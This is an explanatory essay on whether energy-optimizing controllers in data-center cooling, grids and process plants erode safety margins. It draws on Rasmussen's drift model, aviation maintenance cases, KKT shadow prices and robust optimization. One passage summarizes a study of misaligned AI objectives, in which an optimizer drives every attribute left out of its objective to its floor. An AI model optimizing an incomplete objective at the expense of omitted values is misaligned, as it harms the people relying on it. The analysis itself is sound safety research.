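# Do efficiency-optimizing controllers erode safety margins? Learned and predictive control in data-center cooling, power grids and process plants

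## What are operating limits and margins, and what does an optimizing controller do with them?

Automatic controllers run the cooling of data centers, the flow of power across grids, and the furnaces and distillation columns of refineries. The simplest hold a temperature or a pressure steady. Others search for the operating point that uses the least energy or yields the most product, and some of these learn from data how to find it. Engineers give such a controller an objective, which is the quantity it minimizes or maximizes, and a set of limits, which are bounds on its actions or on measured quantities. Margin is the distance between the point where the plant runs and the point where something breaks or stops working. Margin tends to cost money, because a plant that runs with a wide margin often uses more energy or makes less product. The worry is therefore that a controller built for efficiency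 will use up the margin.

### One plant, two levels of control

A chiller plant makes cold water to cool a large building or a data center. Pumps send the water through coils in the air-handling units, fans blow air across the coils, and the water returns warmer. In the chiller's evaporator, a refrigerant absorbs heat from the returning water. In the condenser, the refrigerant gives that heat to a second water loop, which carries it to an outdoor cooling tower. ACHR News' *Chiller Plant Control* gives typical temperatures for a conventional plant of 7 °C (45 °F) for the chilled water and 27 °C (80 °F) for the condenser water. The compressor works harder as the temperature gap between the two loops widens.

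Local control loops make the minute-by-minute adjustments. *Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory* (Pertzborn and Veronica, 2021), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides such a loop into four parts: a process, a measurement of its state, a controller that compares the measurement with a target (the setpoint), and an actuator that carries out the decision. For instance, a sensor reads the temperature of the air leaving a coil, and a valve admits more cold water if the air is too warm. Most loops in building plants compute the valve position $u$ from the gap $e$ between measurement and setpoint and from the running sum of that gap. The formula, $u = K_p e + K_I \int e\,dt$, has two constants that a technician tunes and no term for cost.

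One level up, a supervisory controller takes cost into account when it chooses the setpoints and decides which chillers run. It has to balance machines that work best under different conditions. Pertzborn and Veronica note that an air handler may perform best on water at 1.7 °C (35 °F), while the chiller may run better making water at 12.8 °C (55 °F). A packaged controller from the manufacturer still runs the refrigeration process inside each chiller, so the supervisory controller can change the chiller's target without changing the machine's own protections.

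The chilled-water setpoint needs a lower and an upper limit, according to *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling. The lower limit keeps the water from freezing in the evaporator, and the upper limit keeps it cold enough for the coils to condense enough moisture out of the air. In a set of standard control sequences, ASHRAE (2021) gives 15.6 °C (60 °F) as a typical maximum and advises a lower maximum where the chillers or coils need it.

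ASHRAE's analysis of plants in a variety of climates found that keeping the chilled water as warm as possible saved more energy at the chiller than the extra pumping used. A controller that cuts energy use therefore gives this plant more margin against freezing but less against damp air. It also reduces the margin on a third limit, because most chillers need some minimum pressure difference between condenser and evaporator. Warmer chilled water and cooler tower water both bring the plant closer to that minimum by narrowing the temperature gap across the chiller, so ASHRAE has designers enter a smallest allowable gap from the manufacturer's recommendations.

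### Four lines that people call "the limit"

The controller's limit is a number that a control engineer or the plant's staff enter in software, where anyone with access can read its exact value. In refineries, according to Kern's *Advanced process control*, production planners, process engineers and operations staff decide the limits together and pass them on by computer link, operating order or word of mouth. The number's precision can mislead, because the number doesn't show how far the limit is from the point where trouble starts.

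An alarm is a signal to a person, and ISA (2016), a page from the International Society of Automation, includes the human reaction in its definition. The alarm's threshold is set in a review called rationalization, which ISA (2024) places before detailed design. Plants do not always keep to that threshold. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a vendor's white paper, lists alarm settings that change from one operator to the next as a common problem and attributes this to missing change procedures. Even where the threshold stays fixed, the operator's response is uncertain. ISA holds that designers can only estimate human performance, and doubts that they could confidently assume an operator who fails only once in 100 alarms.

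The automatic trip is the next layer of protection after the operator. It shuts equipment down or drives it to a safe state without human action. *Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer*, from the safety consultancy exida, gives the same order. In a chiller, the manufacturer's controller stops the machine when the refrigerant in the evaporator gets too cold. The factory sets the cutout temperature, but a technician can change it, for example to suit the amount of antifreeze in the water.

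Nuclear regulation has the most detailed rules for where to set a trip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a setting at which automatic action corrects the most severe anticipated abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. ISA's (2018) standard explains that the setting must allow for instrument accuracy, the sensor's environment and small variations in calibration. Even for a single instrument channel, a worked example in Arnholt (2011) derives five quantities, including the channel's uncertainty, an analytical limit and two versions of the trip setpoint. Specialists disagree about how large the allowance should be. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, objected to 2014 draft guidance that, on the institute's reading, allowed only a 2.5% probability of exceeding the analytical limit. Setpoints can also stay wrong for years. In 1999 the NRC wrote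 that improper setpoints may let plants operate outside the conditions their licenses permit, and traced the problem partly to inconsistent definitions and methods.

Physical conditions determine the point at which equipment is damaged. For example, the temperature at which ice forms in an evaporator tube depends on the water flow, the antifreeze and the state of the tube, and it shifts as the equipment ages. The damage point is the most important limit and the one people know least precisely, so engineers work with a calculated substitute. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* refers to protecting "safety and analytical limits". An analytical limit is a value from a safety analysis and can be inaccurate.

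A cooling tower's basin has several of these limits within a few inches of each other. ASHRAE's sequences give one value for the highest normal water level and another for a high-level alarm just below overflow, while the overflow level itself depends on how the basin is built. Some quantities have fewer limits. A building may have no automatic trip for high humidity, because humidity rises slowly and the harm it does is to make rooms unusable.

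### Margin, back-off and slack

Margin is the distance from where the plant runs to where harm or loss of function begins, which may be beyond the stated limit. Back-off is the distance deliberately kept between the average operating point and a limit. Suppose the chilled water has an upper limit of 15.6 °C and averages 14.6 °C, and the coils stop drying the air properly at 17.6 °C. The back-off is then 1 °C and the margin is 3 °C. If the staff raise the limit by 1 °C and keep the same back-off, the margin falls to 2 °C. The original margin would also fall to 2 °C if dirt on the coils made them stop drying the air properly at 16.6 °C, even with the same settings and controller behavior.

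Slack is the room left before a system reaches a limit or runs out of a resource. A chiller running at 70% of its rated load has 30% slack. Some slack is intentional, and some is left over from a designer's caution or a mild day. If a controller's objective counts only energy use, the controller can use up either kind without a penalty.

Margin covers several kinds of trouble, and a plant can meet more than one at a time:

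- Sensor error. If the thermometer reads half a degree low, the water is half a degree warmer than the controller's figures show.
- Disturbances. Pertzborn and Veronica mention changes in chiller operation, fan speed and pump speed. ASHRAE warns that a chiller which starts with a high setpoint often cools the water too quickly, overshoots and shuts itself off.
- Model error. Kern recalls that refinery engineers once expected a process model to last indefinitely, then cut the figure to five years and later to two.
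- Equipment failure. When ASHRAE's sequences swap a large chiller for a small one, both run for five minutes while the new machine proves that it works. Those minutes are slack that somebody wrote in on purpose.
- Time for people and protective systems to respond.

*Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, divides the time between an initiating failure and damage into two parts: the time until the process reaches the trip setpoint, and the time left for the trip to work. Running nearer the trip setpoint shortens the first part. If a pump fails and the water in the example warms by half a degree a minute, a margin of 3 °C lasts six minutes and a margin of 2 °C lasts four. An operator who needs five minutes to find the fault and start another pump has enough time only with the 3 °C margin.

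### How rules, predictive control and learning choose an action

A fixed rule specifies in advance how a controller responds to a measurement. *Chiller energy optimization systems versus building automation systems*, from Consulting-Specifying Engineer, gives the example of starting the next chiller if demand exceeds 90% of the running chillers' capacity or if the water stays above its setpoint for five minutes. Limits appear in these rules as thresholds and as the ends of a permitted range. ASHRAE's "Trim & Respond" rule, in the version for coils with their own pumps, raises the chilled-water setpoint by 0.75 °F every five minutes and lowers it again when enough requests for colder water come in. If too few come in, the setpoint climbs from 45 °F to its 60 °F maximum in 20 steps, or 100 minutes, and stays there. A fixed rule can therefore bring a plant to its limit without optimization or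 learning.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to plan ahead. At each step it searches for the sequence of moves with the lowest predicted cost, makes only the first move, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. The ASHRAE handbook describes an MPC controller for ice storage, built by Henze and colleagues in 1997, that plans over a 24-hour period and might replan every 30 minutes. Limits are written into the calculation as inequalities. In the handbook's general form, the optimizer minimizes the summed operating cost $\sum_i J_i$ of the components subject to $h_i \ge 0$, where each $h_i$ can stand for the room left before a limit. The optimizer rejects any plan whose predicted temperatures cross a limit, but if the model predicts water temperatures half a degree too low, the real water can exceed its limit by half a degree.

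Reinforcement learning (RL) uses trials, in simulation or on the plant, or recorded data to learn a policy, a mapping from the plant's state to an action, with the lowest expected total cost. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, include two kinds of limit in the problem. Each action must lie in an allowed set, $u_t \in \mathbb{U}(x_t)$, and the state must stay in an allowed region with high probability, $\mathbb{P}[x_t \in \mathbb{X}_t] \ge 1 - \delta_t$. Engineers can enforce a simple bound on actions exactly by clipping the policy's output. The limit on the state allows some violations. With $\delta_t = 0.01$ and a decision every five minutes, the plant could spend about 14 minutes a day outside the region on average. The usual framework for constrained RL is looser still because it typically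 satisfies limits only in expectation, which Bloor and colleagues judge insufficient for most engineering systems. For example, a policy allowed an average of five minutes a day over the limit could stay within it for 19 days and exceed it for 100 minutes on the twentieth.

A plant can combine these methods. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which an RL agent sets economic schedules and an MPC layer beneath it keeps the process within its constraints.

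### Three claims inside one question

To ask whether efficiency-optimizing controllers erode safety margins is to ask three things at once, and the answers can differ.

The controller may run the plant nearer its stated limit than people would. Kern says that operators tend to keep the process farther from constraints and make fewer adjustments than multivariable control, which adjusts many loops together. He says the automation backs away as a constraint approaches and follows it as it recedes. Kern sells a rival to MPC, so he has a stake in comparisons between the products, but less of one in this remark, which also covers his own product. Comparing the plant's distance to the limit before and after the controller goes into service, under similar loads, would test the claim directly.

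Running closer to an operating limit does not necessarily bring the plant closer to real danger. The water in the example could be a full degree closer to its limit and still be safe, if whoever set the limit put it far inside the region where the coils work. If the coils foul, the plant can also get closer to danger with no change in the water temperature. Setpoint records are therefore not enough to judge the danger. That requires failure tests, incident records and measurements of wear, as well as knowledge of where damage begins, which is the least certain of the boundaries.

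The limits themselves may also change over time. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how work drifts toward danger under pressure to save cost and effort. An optimizer could contribute to such drift without ever violating a limit, if people cite the savings it makes at one limit as a reason to loosen it. Kern reports that most limits rarely change and that a handful vary with the feedstock, the season or equipment out of service. The Siemens list of alarm problems suggests that practice is less orderly. Neither source gives counts, and alarm thresholds are not the same as the controller's limits. Testing whether optimizers contribute to drift would require a history of each limit, including its old and new values, who approved each change and why.

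## How does Rasmussen's account of drift apply to a controller?

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traced the drift toward danger to the ordinary efforts of people at work. He came to the subject from control engineering, and his research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory began with control and safety systems for hazardous process plants. Comparison with accident records led him from the equipment to its operators, then to managers and regulators. His account therefore describes people. It has to be adapted somewhat for a controller, and parts of it don't apply.

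### Three boundaries and two gradients

Rasmussen describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organization fails economically beyond the first, and the workload becomes more than people will accept beyond the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which the work is no longer safe. An accident may follow if crossing this boundary is irreversible.

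Two gradients act on the people inside this space. The economic gradient comes from management's pressure for efficiency and pushes them away from economic failure. The workload gradient comes from their own preference for less effort and pushes them away from overwork. Together, the gradients push them toward the boundary of acceptable performance.

The gradients can shift behavior because people never do a job in exactly the same way twice. Local conditions change, and instructions leave many choices open. Rasmussen compares the resulting variation to Brownian movements, the random jostling of molecules in a gas, but people keep the variations that cost less or take less effort. Suppose a chiller operator tries a new water temperature every week, 0.1 °C warmer or cooler with equal odds. Warmer settings cut the electricity bill, so the operator keeps those and reverses the cooler ones. After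 a year, about 26 small increases have raised the temperature by 2.6 °C without anyone deciding on that total.

Rasmussen's diagram also shows a perceived boundary that lies short of the real one, with an error margin between the two. Safety campaigns create a "counter gradient", a pressure away from the boundary that helps to keep people from crossing it. He expects the need for this pressure never to end, because a campaign works only while it continues. Widening the margin may achieve little, since people tend to adapt to the extra room. Safety can even get worse if the change that widens the margin leaves less room for recovery or makes the loss of control more abrupt.

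Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible and let people learn to cope with them. He adds that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding large margins, which pressure is likely to erode unpredictably. By that reasoning, a controller that runs steadily near a well-founded limit could be safer than a crew that keeps a wide but poorly defined margin.

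### Why each step goes unnoticed

Rasmussen points out that when one of a plant's several defenses lapses, such as an alarm or an automatic trip, nothing visible happens. Suppose a plant has three independent defenses that each fail once in 100 demands. All three will fail together once in a million demands. With only two defenses, the figure is once in 10,000. If the plant calls on its defenses ten times a year, losing one cuts the expected wait for an accident from 100,000 years to 1,000. The risk is a hundred times higher, but the staff would probably not see an accident during their careers either way. Rasmussen concludes that such defenses are likely to degenerate systematically when cost pressure dominates.

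Redundancy also makes one person's safe boundary depend on what other people have done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about vessel design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and berths all contributed, and each department sought savings in its own area without a view of the whole. Similarly, an engineer could let a chiller's optimizer run closer to the freezing limit, expecting the trip to catch any error, while a maintenance planner postpones testing the trip because the optimizer has never set it off.

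In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker calls the process "drift into failure" and traces it through the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 that went into the Pacific in 2000 after the screw-and-nut assembly that moves its horizontal tail failed. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the task moved to a card that called for grease every eight months, with no limit on flight hours, which at Alaska came to about 2,550 hours. No single increase after 1985 exceeded 60%, but the final interval was at least seven times the original recommendation. Some of the increases happened only because the greasing was part of a general maintenance check that became less frequent.

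Inspections of the screw's thread also became less frequent, going from every 2,500 hours to about every 9,550. At the last one, in 1997, the play between nut and screw measured 0.040 inch, exactly the allowable limit. A repeat check gave a lower figure, and the aircraft went back into service with its old parts. Technicians didn't have to keep the measurements, so nobody could see a trend. Dekker says the extensions broke no rules and the regulator agreed to the changes in the inspection interval. But the longer schedule may not be the whole explanation, because the recovered screw showed no evidence of adequate grease from its last scheduled lubrication.

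Dekker attributes such drift partly to unequal feedback. An airline can measure the time and money it saves almost at once, but it can't easily measure how much safety it gave up. An accident-free record is weak evidence of safety. If a plant runs for 1,000 days without an accident, the data are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a daily accident probability as high as 0.3%, or about one accident a year. Even that calculation assumes that conditions stayed the same throughout.

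Rasmussen and Dekker both base their accounts on disasters. Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and Dekker cites a crash. Neither counts the cases in which longer intervals and thinner margins did no harm. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* presents the migration as a "natural tendency" that Rasmussen observed, but cases chosen because they ended in disaster can't establish how common the tendency is. The cases do provide a believable mechanism and show that it can lead to disaster.

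### An accepted limit that moves

Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, applied the model to hospitals and made two additions. The first is an operating point, which represents the organization's current state and moves around the space. The second is a marginal boundary, the line the organization treats as the edge of acceptable operation. This line lies inside the accident boundary, but nobody knows exactly how far inside, because only accidents show unambiguously where the accident boundary is.

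People sometimes cross the marginal boundary on purpose, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". Usually nothing bad happens, and the organization may decide that the boundary was too cautious. For example, suppose a crew exceeds the accepted water temperature by 0.4 °C every summer, and every autumn the plant raises the accepted temperature by half the excess. The boundary then moves 0.2 °C a year, or 2 °C in a decade. Painful, publicized accidents usually bring it back all at once. Cook and Rasmussen expect the same creep with new technology. Information systems may push the accident boundary outward, but the marginal boundary can follow and cancel the gain.

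The size of the operating point's movements matters as much as its position. A system can run near the margin for a long time if it moves only in small steps. "Going solid" is nuclear slang for a boiler that has filled with liquid and become hard to control, and Cook and Rasmussen use it for a hospital with no free beds. A surgical patient there couldn't leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. A patient in recovery was waiting for an intensive care bed, the patient in that bed for a ward bed, and the ward patient for a relative to drive him home. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks. Full beds can improve a hospital's finances, but they remove the slack that keeps one unit's delay from reaching the next.

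Morrison and Wears simulated the theory in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2017). They used system dynamics, which represents an organization as quantities that build up or drain away, linked by feedback loops. In their model, pressure for better performance makes the boundary of acceptable performance drift, and the organization can end up operating close to the margin, at very high risk of a catastrophe. Across a variety of scenarios, the model reproduced the behavior that Rasmussen and others had described. This supports the theory's logic by showing that the forces Rasmussen named are enough to produce the drift he described. However, a match with a verbal description doesn't show how often or how fast real organizations drift.

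### The model, term by term

| In Rasmussen's model | For a controller | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Operating point | The plant's temperatures, pressures and flows | Well, where sensors measure them |
| Economic gradient | The objective, such as energy used per hour | Closely |
| Local adaptation | Exploration, in which a learning controller tries actions to find out what they do | Only for controllers that learn by trial |
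| Boundary of acceptable performance | The stated limit | Loosely, because harm may begin somewhere else |
| Workload gradient | No counterpart inside the controller | It acts on the people who supervise, approve and maintain it |
| Economic failure | No counterpart inside the controller | It concerns the owner |
| Counter gradient | Back-off, or a penalty for coming close to a limit | It lasts until someone changes the number |

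The closest parallel is between management pressure in Rasmussen's account and a controller's objective. Management pressure reaches a worker as a budget or a deadline, and its strength is hard to judge. But an objective's pull toward a limit can be measured by its shadow price, which is how much the objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. That pull doesn't depend on whether the business is in trouble, so a controller that minimizes energy will keep cutting energy use for even small savings, as steadily in a profitable year as in a bad one, unless its designers program it to stop.

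A controller's exploration resembles local adaptation in Rasmussen's account because both produce variations from which the gradient selects. This holds for reinforcement learning on a running plant, but a predictive controller normally chooses moves using a model it already has, and most of the variation around its plan comes from weather, load and faults.

The controller's stated limit is more like Cook and Rasmussen's marginal boundary than the accident boundary, because people set both the limit and the marginal boundary at some distance from danger and can move them. A crew usually has information besides the limit. An operator who notices damp walls, for example, may stop short of the permitted water temperature. The controller will continue to the limit unless engineers have given it a humidity reading and an objective or constraint that depends on it.

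### Where the comparison breaks down

Speed is the most obvious difference. The ASHRAE reset rule described earlier can reach its maximum in 100 minutes, whereas the greasing interval on the MD-80 and its predecessor took three decades to reach 2,550 hours. A controller can move all the way to its limit on the first suitable day and then stay there for years. The temperature record would show one early step followed by a flat line, and someone looking for a gradual change might wrongly conclude that the plant was safe from drift.

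People also break rules, and Rasmussen thinks they nearly always do. He notes that civil servants who want to strike can simply work according to the rules. A controller with a hard limit on its own setpoint obeys that limit every time, although a learned policy whose limits hold only on average can exceed them. Strict obedience removes the excursions that contribute to marginal creep in Cook and Rasmussen's account. But it also means a controller can't make a sensible exception that nobody programmed, and Rasmussen finds many violations quite rational, because the author of a rule usually has one task in mind while the operator is handling several.

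A controller also has more than one safety boundary to stay within. *Transgressing the boundaries*, an essay on the safety researcher David Woods, describes Rasmussen's diagram as a space of human work with a single safety boundary. It describes Woods's "envelope" as a region with several boundaries, where crossing any of them can lead to an accident. The envelope fits a chiller better, because warmer water increases the margin against freezing but reduces the margin against damp air.

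The workload gradient still affects the people who operate and maintain the controller. Operators have sometimes asked for automation to save effort. Once it is running, an engineer can save more effort by leaving an old model in place, skipping a calibration or approving a limit without repeating the analysis behind it. The controller's objective does not include these shortcuts, and good results make each one easier to justify.

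Slow drift can therefore continue around a controller that never violates a limit. It moves to the things that the controller takes as given:

- The limits. Dekker describes how organizations loosen original engineering constraints as operating experience accumulates, often without noticing that they have done so. The numbers in an optimizer are open to the same treatment.
- The model. Dekker, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warns that a controller's internal model easily stops matching the system. He has regulators and maintenance committees in mind, but the warning applies literally to the aging refinery models that Kern described.
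- The sensors. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," Rasmussen writes. A controller that holds a reading exactly at its target passes any error in the reading on to the plant.

These changes can add up. In the chilled-water example from the previous section, the limit is 15.6 °C, the average is 14.6 °C, and the coils stop drying the air properly at 17.6 °C. Suppose that over five years the staff raise the limit by 0.5 °C, the thermometer drifts until it reads 0.5 °C too low, and dirt lowers the coils' threshold by 0.5 °C. The controller keeps its 1 °C back-off the whole time and logs no violation, but the true average is now 15.6 °C and the threshold 17.1 °C, so the margin has halved from 3 °C to 1.5 °C. A crew that had always run the water at 13 °C would have the same thermometer error and dirt, but would have started with a larger margin.

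### Can anyone measure the drift?

A skeptic can object that Rasmussen's account is only a metaphor. A gradient in physics has units, but his diagram has no scale on which to place a hospital or a refinery. The theory then risks explaining every outcome, because an investigator can say that an organization drifted across the boundary if it had an accident and hasn't reached the boundary yet if it didn't. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports a similar complaint about disaster incubation theory, a related account of gradual migration. Proponents of normal accident theory, which treats accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems as inevitable, considered it useful only in hindsight. The sociologist Scott Snook investigated accidents with that criticism in mind and developed the idea of practical drift, but his evidence still came from accidents.

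Cook and Rasmussen reported few research results on how to track an operating point over time, and they called for better metrics. The problem remains open for software. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) explains that many useful signals, including effort and remaining margin, are measured as shares of a whole. When one share rises, another has to fall, so a standard anomaly detector can mistake a harmless trade-off for growing risk. The software's structure also changes, so a monitoring scheme may be out of date before the rare event it was meant to predict occurs.

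One reply is that people can watch for drift without knowing exactly where the boundary is. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents Leveson's view that migration toward higher risk is predictable and that leading indicators can reveal it during operation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) offers a way to build such an indicator by converting the probability in a safety target into a threshold for how often some event may occur. Suppose the approved safety analysis for a chiller is based on an average of one low-temperature trip every two years. If trips happen independently at that rate, four or more in one year would occur by chance in only about 0.2% of years. Four trips in a year would be a good reason to suspect that the plant no longer matches its analysis, even if nothing has broken.

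The reply is strongest for plants under automatic control, where several of the missing coordinates are available. The control system can log the operating point and the stated limit, the objective has units, and calibration shows how large a sensor's error has become. Rasmussen named power and process plants as systems where predictive analysis can state the preconditions of safe operation explicitly, although he noted that such analyses had mostly been used to approve new installations. The point at which damage occurs is still uncertain, so the measurements can show that the operating point is moving toward a limit, or that the limit itself has moved, but not how far the plant is from damage.

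If Rasmussen's drift is at work, most changes to a plant's limits should go in the direction that saves money. They should come in small steps during quiet periods and reverse sharply after an incident. A plant that tightens its limits as often as it relaxes them would count against the theory. A steady trend toward looser limits would be harder to interpret, because cautious designers may have set the first limits too tight and later staff may have had good reason to relax them. To tell drift from learning, an investigator would have to find out whether anyone tested where harm begins before relaxing the limit.

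## Does optimization always end at a limit?

In Rasmussen's account, people approach a boundary through many small adjustments. An optimizer can calculate the whole move at once, and it will settle at a limit if its objective is still improving there. A linear objective keeps improving up to a limit unless it is flat. With a curved objective, rising losses may cancel further gains before the controller reaches the limit. A learning controller can also stop short of the limit because its training never finds the best policy.

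### Why linear problems end at a corner

A linear program is an optimization problem whose objective and limits are straight-line functions of the decisions. It minimizes $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$. The vector $x$ lists the decisions, such as setpoints, $c$ lists how much one unit of each adds to the objective, and each row of $Ax \le b$ is one limit. The allowed region is a polygon when there are two setpoints and a solid with flat faces when there are more.

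If the region is bounded, every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. Because the cost is linear, the cost at that point is the same weighted average of the corners' costs. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so no point can cost less than the lowest-cost corner. A point along an edge can tie with that corner if both ends of the edge have the lowest cost, but an interior point can tie only if every corner does. In a plant with linear costs, each step in a money-saving direction saves as much as the one before it, so the optimizer continues until it reaches a limit.

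The corner also determines how many limits bind. A limit binds when the plant runs exactly at it. At an ordinary optimum with $n$ decisions, $n$ limits bind, according to *First order dependence on uncertainty sets in robust optimization* (2010). A plant with 10 setpoints and 40 limits would therefore run at 10 of its limits and have slack at the other 30. Those 10 may have little to do with safety, since the end of a valve's travel and a product specification are limits too. Small changes in the data leave the slack limits slack, so errors matter first at the limits that bind.

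### What a limit costs

Most plants have some curved costs. The general test for an optimum is a set of equations and inequalities called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a controller that minimizes a cost $f(x)$ subject to limits $g_i(x) \le 0$, they attach a number $\lambda_i$, the multiplier, to each limit:

$$\nabla f(x^*) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla g_i(x^*) = 0, \qquad g_i(x^*) \le 0, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i\, g_i(x^*) = 0.$$

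The first equation balances the objective's pull toward lower cost at the optimum $x^*$ against the resistance of the limits, so any small move that cuts cost would break a limit. The two inequalities require the plant to respect every limit and each limit's multiplier to be zero or positive, which means a limit can only hold the plant back. The last equation, called complementary slackness, makes the multiplier zero whenever a limit has room left, so a positive multiplier means the plant is exactly at that limit. For smooth problems that meet mild regularity conditions, every optimum satisfies these equations and inequalities. If the cost and the limits are also convex (bowl-shaped or flat), any point that satisfies them is an optimum.

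The multiplier is also the shadow price. To see why, loosen one binding limit from $g(x) \le 0$ to $g(x) \le b$, and let $V(b)$ be the lowest cost the plant can then reach. As long as the limit binds, the optimum moves with it, so $g(x^*(b)) = b$. Differentiating both sides gives $\nabla g \cdot dx^*/db = 1$. The first KKT equation allows $-\lambda \nabla g$ to replace $\nabla f$ when this is the only binding limit, so

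$$\frac{dV}{db} = \nabla f \cdot \frac{dx^*}{db} = -\lambda\, \nabla g \cdot \frac{dx^*}{db} = -\lambda.$$

Loosening the limit slightly therefore cuts the cost by $\lambda$ per unit of loosening. Other binding limits add nothing to this change as long as they stay fixed. By complementary slackness, the plant at the optimum has no room left at any limit with a positive $\lambda$, which is any limit where loosening would cut the cost at that rate.

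### The same temperature with and without wear

Suppose, for illustration, that a controller chooses the temperature $T$ of the air that cools a data hall. The hourly energy cost is $100 - 2(T - 20)$ for $T$ in °C, and the staff have set an upper limit of 27 °C. Each extra degree saves 2, so the optimum is at the limit, $T = 27$, where the cost is 86. The first KKT equation reduces to $-2 + \lambda = 0$, so the shadow price $\lambda$ is 2 per degree.

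Suppose warmer air also causes wear and risk worth $0.2(T - 20)^2$ an hour, and an engineer adds that term to the objective. The slope of the total cost is then $-2 + 0.4(T - 20)$, which reaches zero at 25 °C. The limit of 27 no longer binds, so its shadow price falls to zero. A limit of 24 would bind, because the slope there is $-0.4$, and its shadow price would be 0.4 per degree. Raising that limit by one degree would save only 0.2, because the saving per degree falls to zero at 25. The shadow price is the rate of saving at the limit, so it can overstate the value of a large change.

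| Temperature (°C) | Energy cost | Wear and risk cost | Total cost | Rate of saving per extra degree, energy only | Rate of saving per extra degree, with wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 92 | 3.2 | 95.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 2 | 0 |
| 27 | 86 | 9.8 | 95.8 | 2 | −0.8 |
| 30 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 2 | −2 |

At 27 °C, the energy-only controller has cut the electricity bill by 14 compared with 20 °C, but after wear and risk the plant is only 4.2 better off, and a cooler setting would be better. At 30 °C, wear and risk cancel the entire saving. The energy-only shadow price is still 2 per degree, so a manager who looks only at energy has as much reason to go from 29 to 30 °C as from 24 to 25 °C.

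If an extra degree saved 0.02 instead of 2, the energy-only controller would still go to 27 °C, but the controller with the wear term would stop at 20.05 °C.

Even at 27 °C the plant may still have margin, depending on how far from danger the staff set the limit.

### Quantities that the objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about this problem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives an optimizer an objective that covers only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but the attributes draw on a shared resource, so they can't all increase indefinitely. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

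If the optimization settles at a point, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score better, so the process couldn't have settled there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If each attribute's floor is zero, the best split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing the sum of only two attributes raises each of them to 7.07 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, overall utility rose at first and then fell as optimization continued, whichever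 pair the objective contained.

Ending at the floor need not be a disaster and, according to the paper, may not even be suboptimal. The harm depends on how low the floor is. The paper's main theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor and if pushing the world far in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable. For a plant controller, the stated limits act as floors. In the example, the 27 °C limit stops the energy-only controller from raising wear and risk above 9.8 an hour. A well-placed limit can therefore contain the damage from an incomplete objective. If a quantity has neither a term in the objective nor a limit, only physical limits stop its decline.

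The theorem assumes that the attributes compete, but in a plant they don't always. A controller that saves energy by raising the chilled-water temperature also widens the margin against freezing, even if its objective has no term for freezing. Only omitted quantities that trade off against the objective are at risk. The model also assumes that the optimizer eventually reaches the best available score, but a real controller may stop earlier.

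Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. The first is to hold the attributes omitted from the objective constant, so that every gain in the objective is a real gain, but they expect this to be hard when those attributes are many and unknown. The second is for people to regularly revise the objective to include whatever matters most at the current state. Improvement is then certain only near that state, and only if the optimizer sacrifices omitted attributes solely for gains in the objective and moves slowly compared with the revisions. The last condition is hard to meet in a chiller plant, where a controller can reach its limit within hours but staff might review the objective once a year.

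### Small errors at a corner

An optimizer satisfies the limits as the model calculates them. If the plan sits right at a limit and errors in the data are equally likely in either direction, the real plant breaks the limit about half the time. The violation may be tiny, but it can be large when the limit depends on a small difference between large numbers. Suppose a plant must remove at least 1 kW more heat than its equipment produces, and the optimizer plans for 1,000 kW of cooling against 999 kW of heat. If the cooling is 0.01% lower than planned and the heat 0.01% higher, the surplus is 0.8 kW, which is 20% below the required minimum.

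Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for this effect in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a well-known collection of test problems. They solved each problem as given, then made random changes to coefficients such as 8.598819, which looked like measured properties of some process and were unlikely to be known to seven digits. They left alone coefficients in equations and coefficients that were simple fractions, which probably expressed the structure of the problem.

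*Robust optimization* (2002) found that with random errors of only 0.01%, the optimal solutions to 13 of the 90 problems violated at least one limit by more than 50% of the limit's value. It also tested robust solutions, which satisfy the limits for every error within a stated range. Protecting against errors of 0.1%, ten times larger, never worsened the objective by more than 1%, so the ordinary optimum in these problems had given up a useful margin for very little gain.

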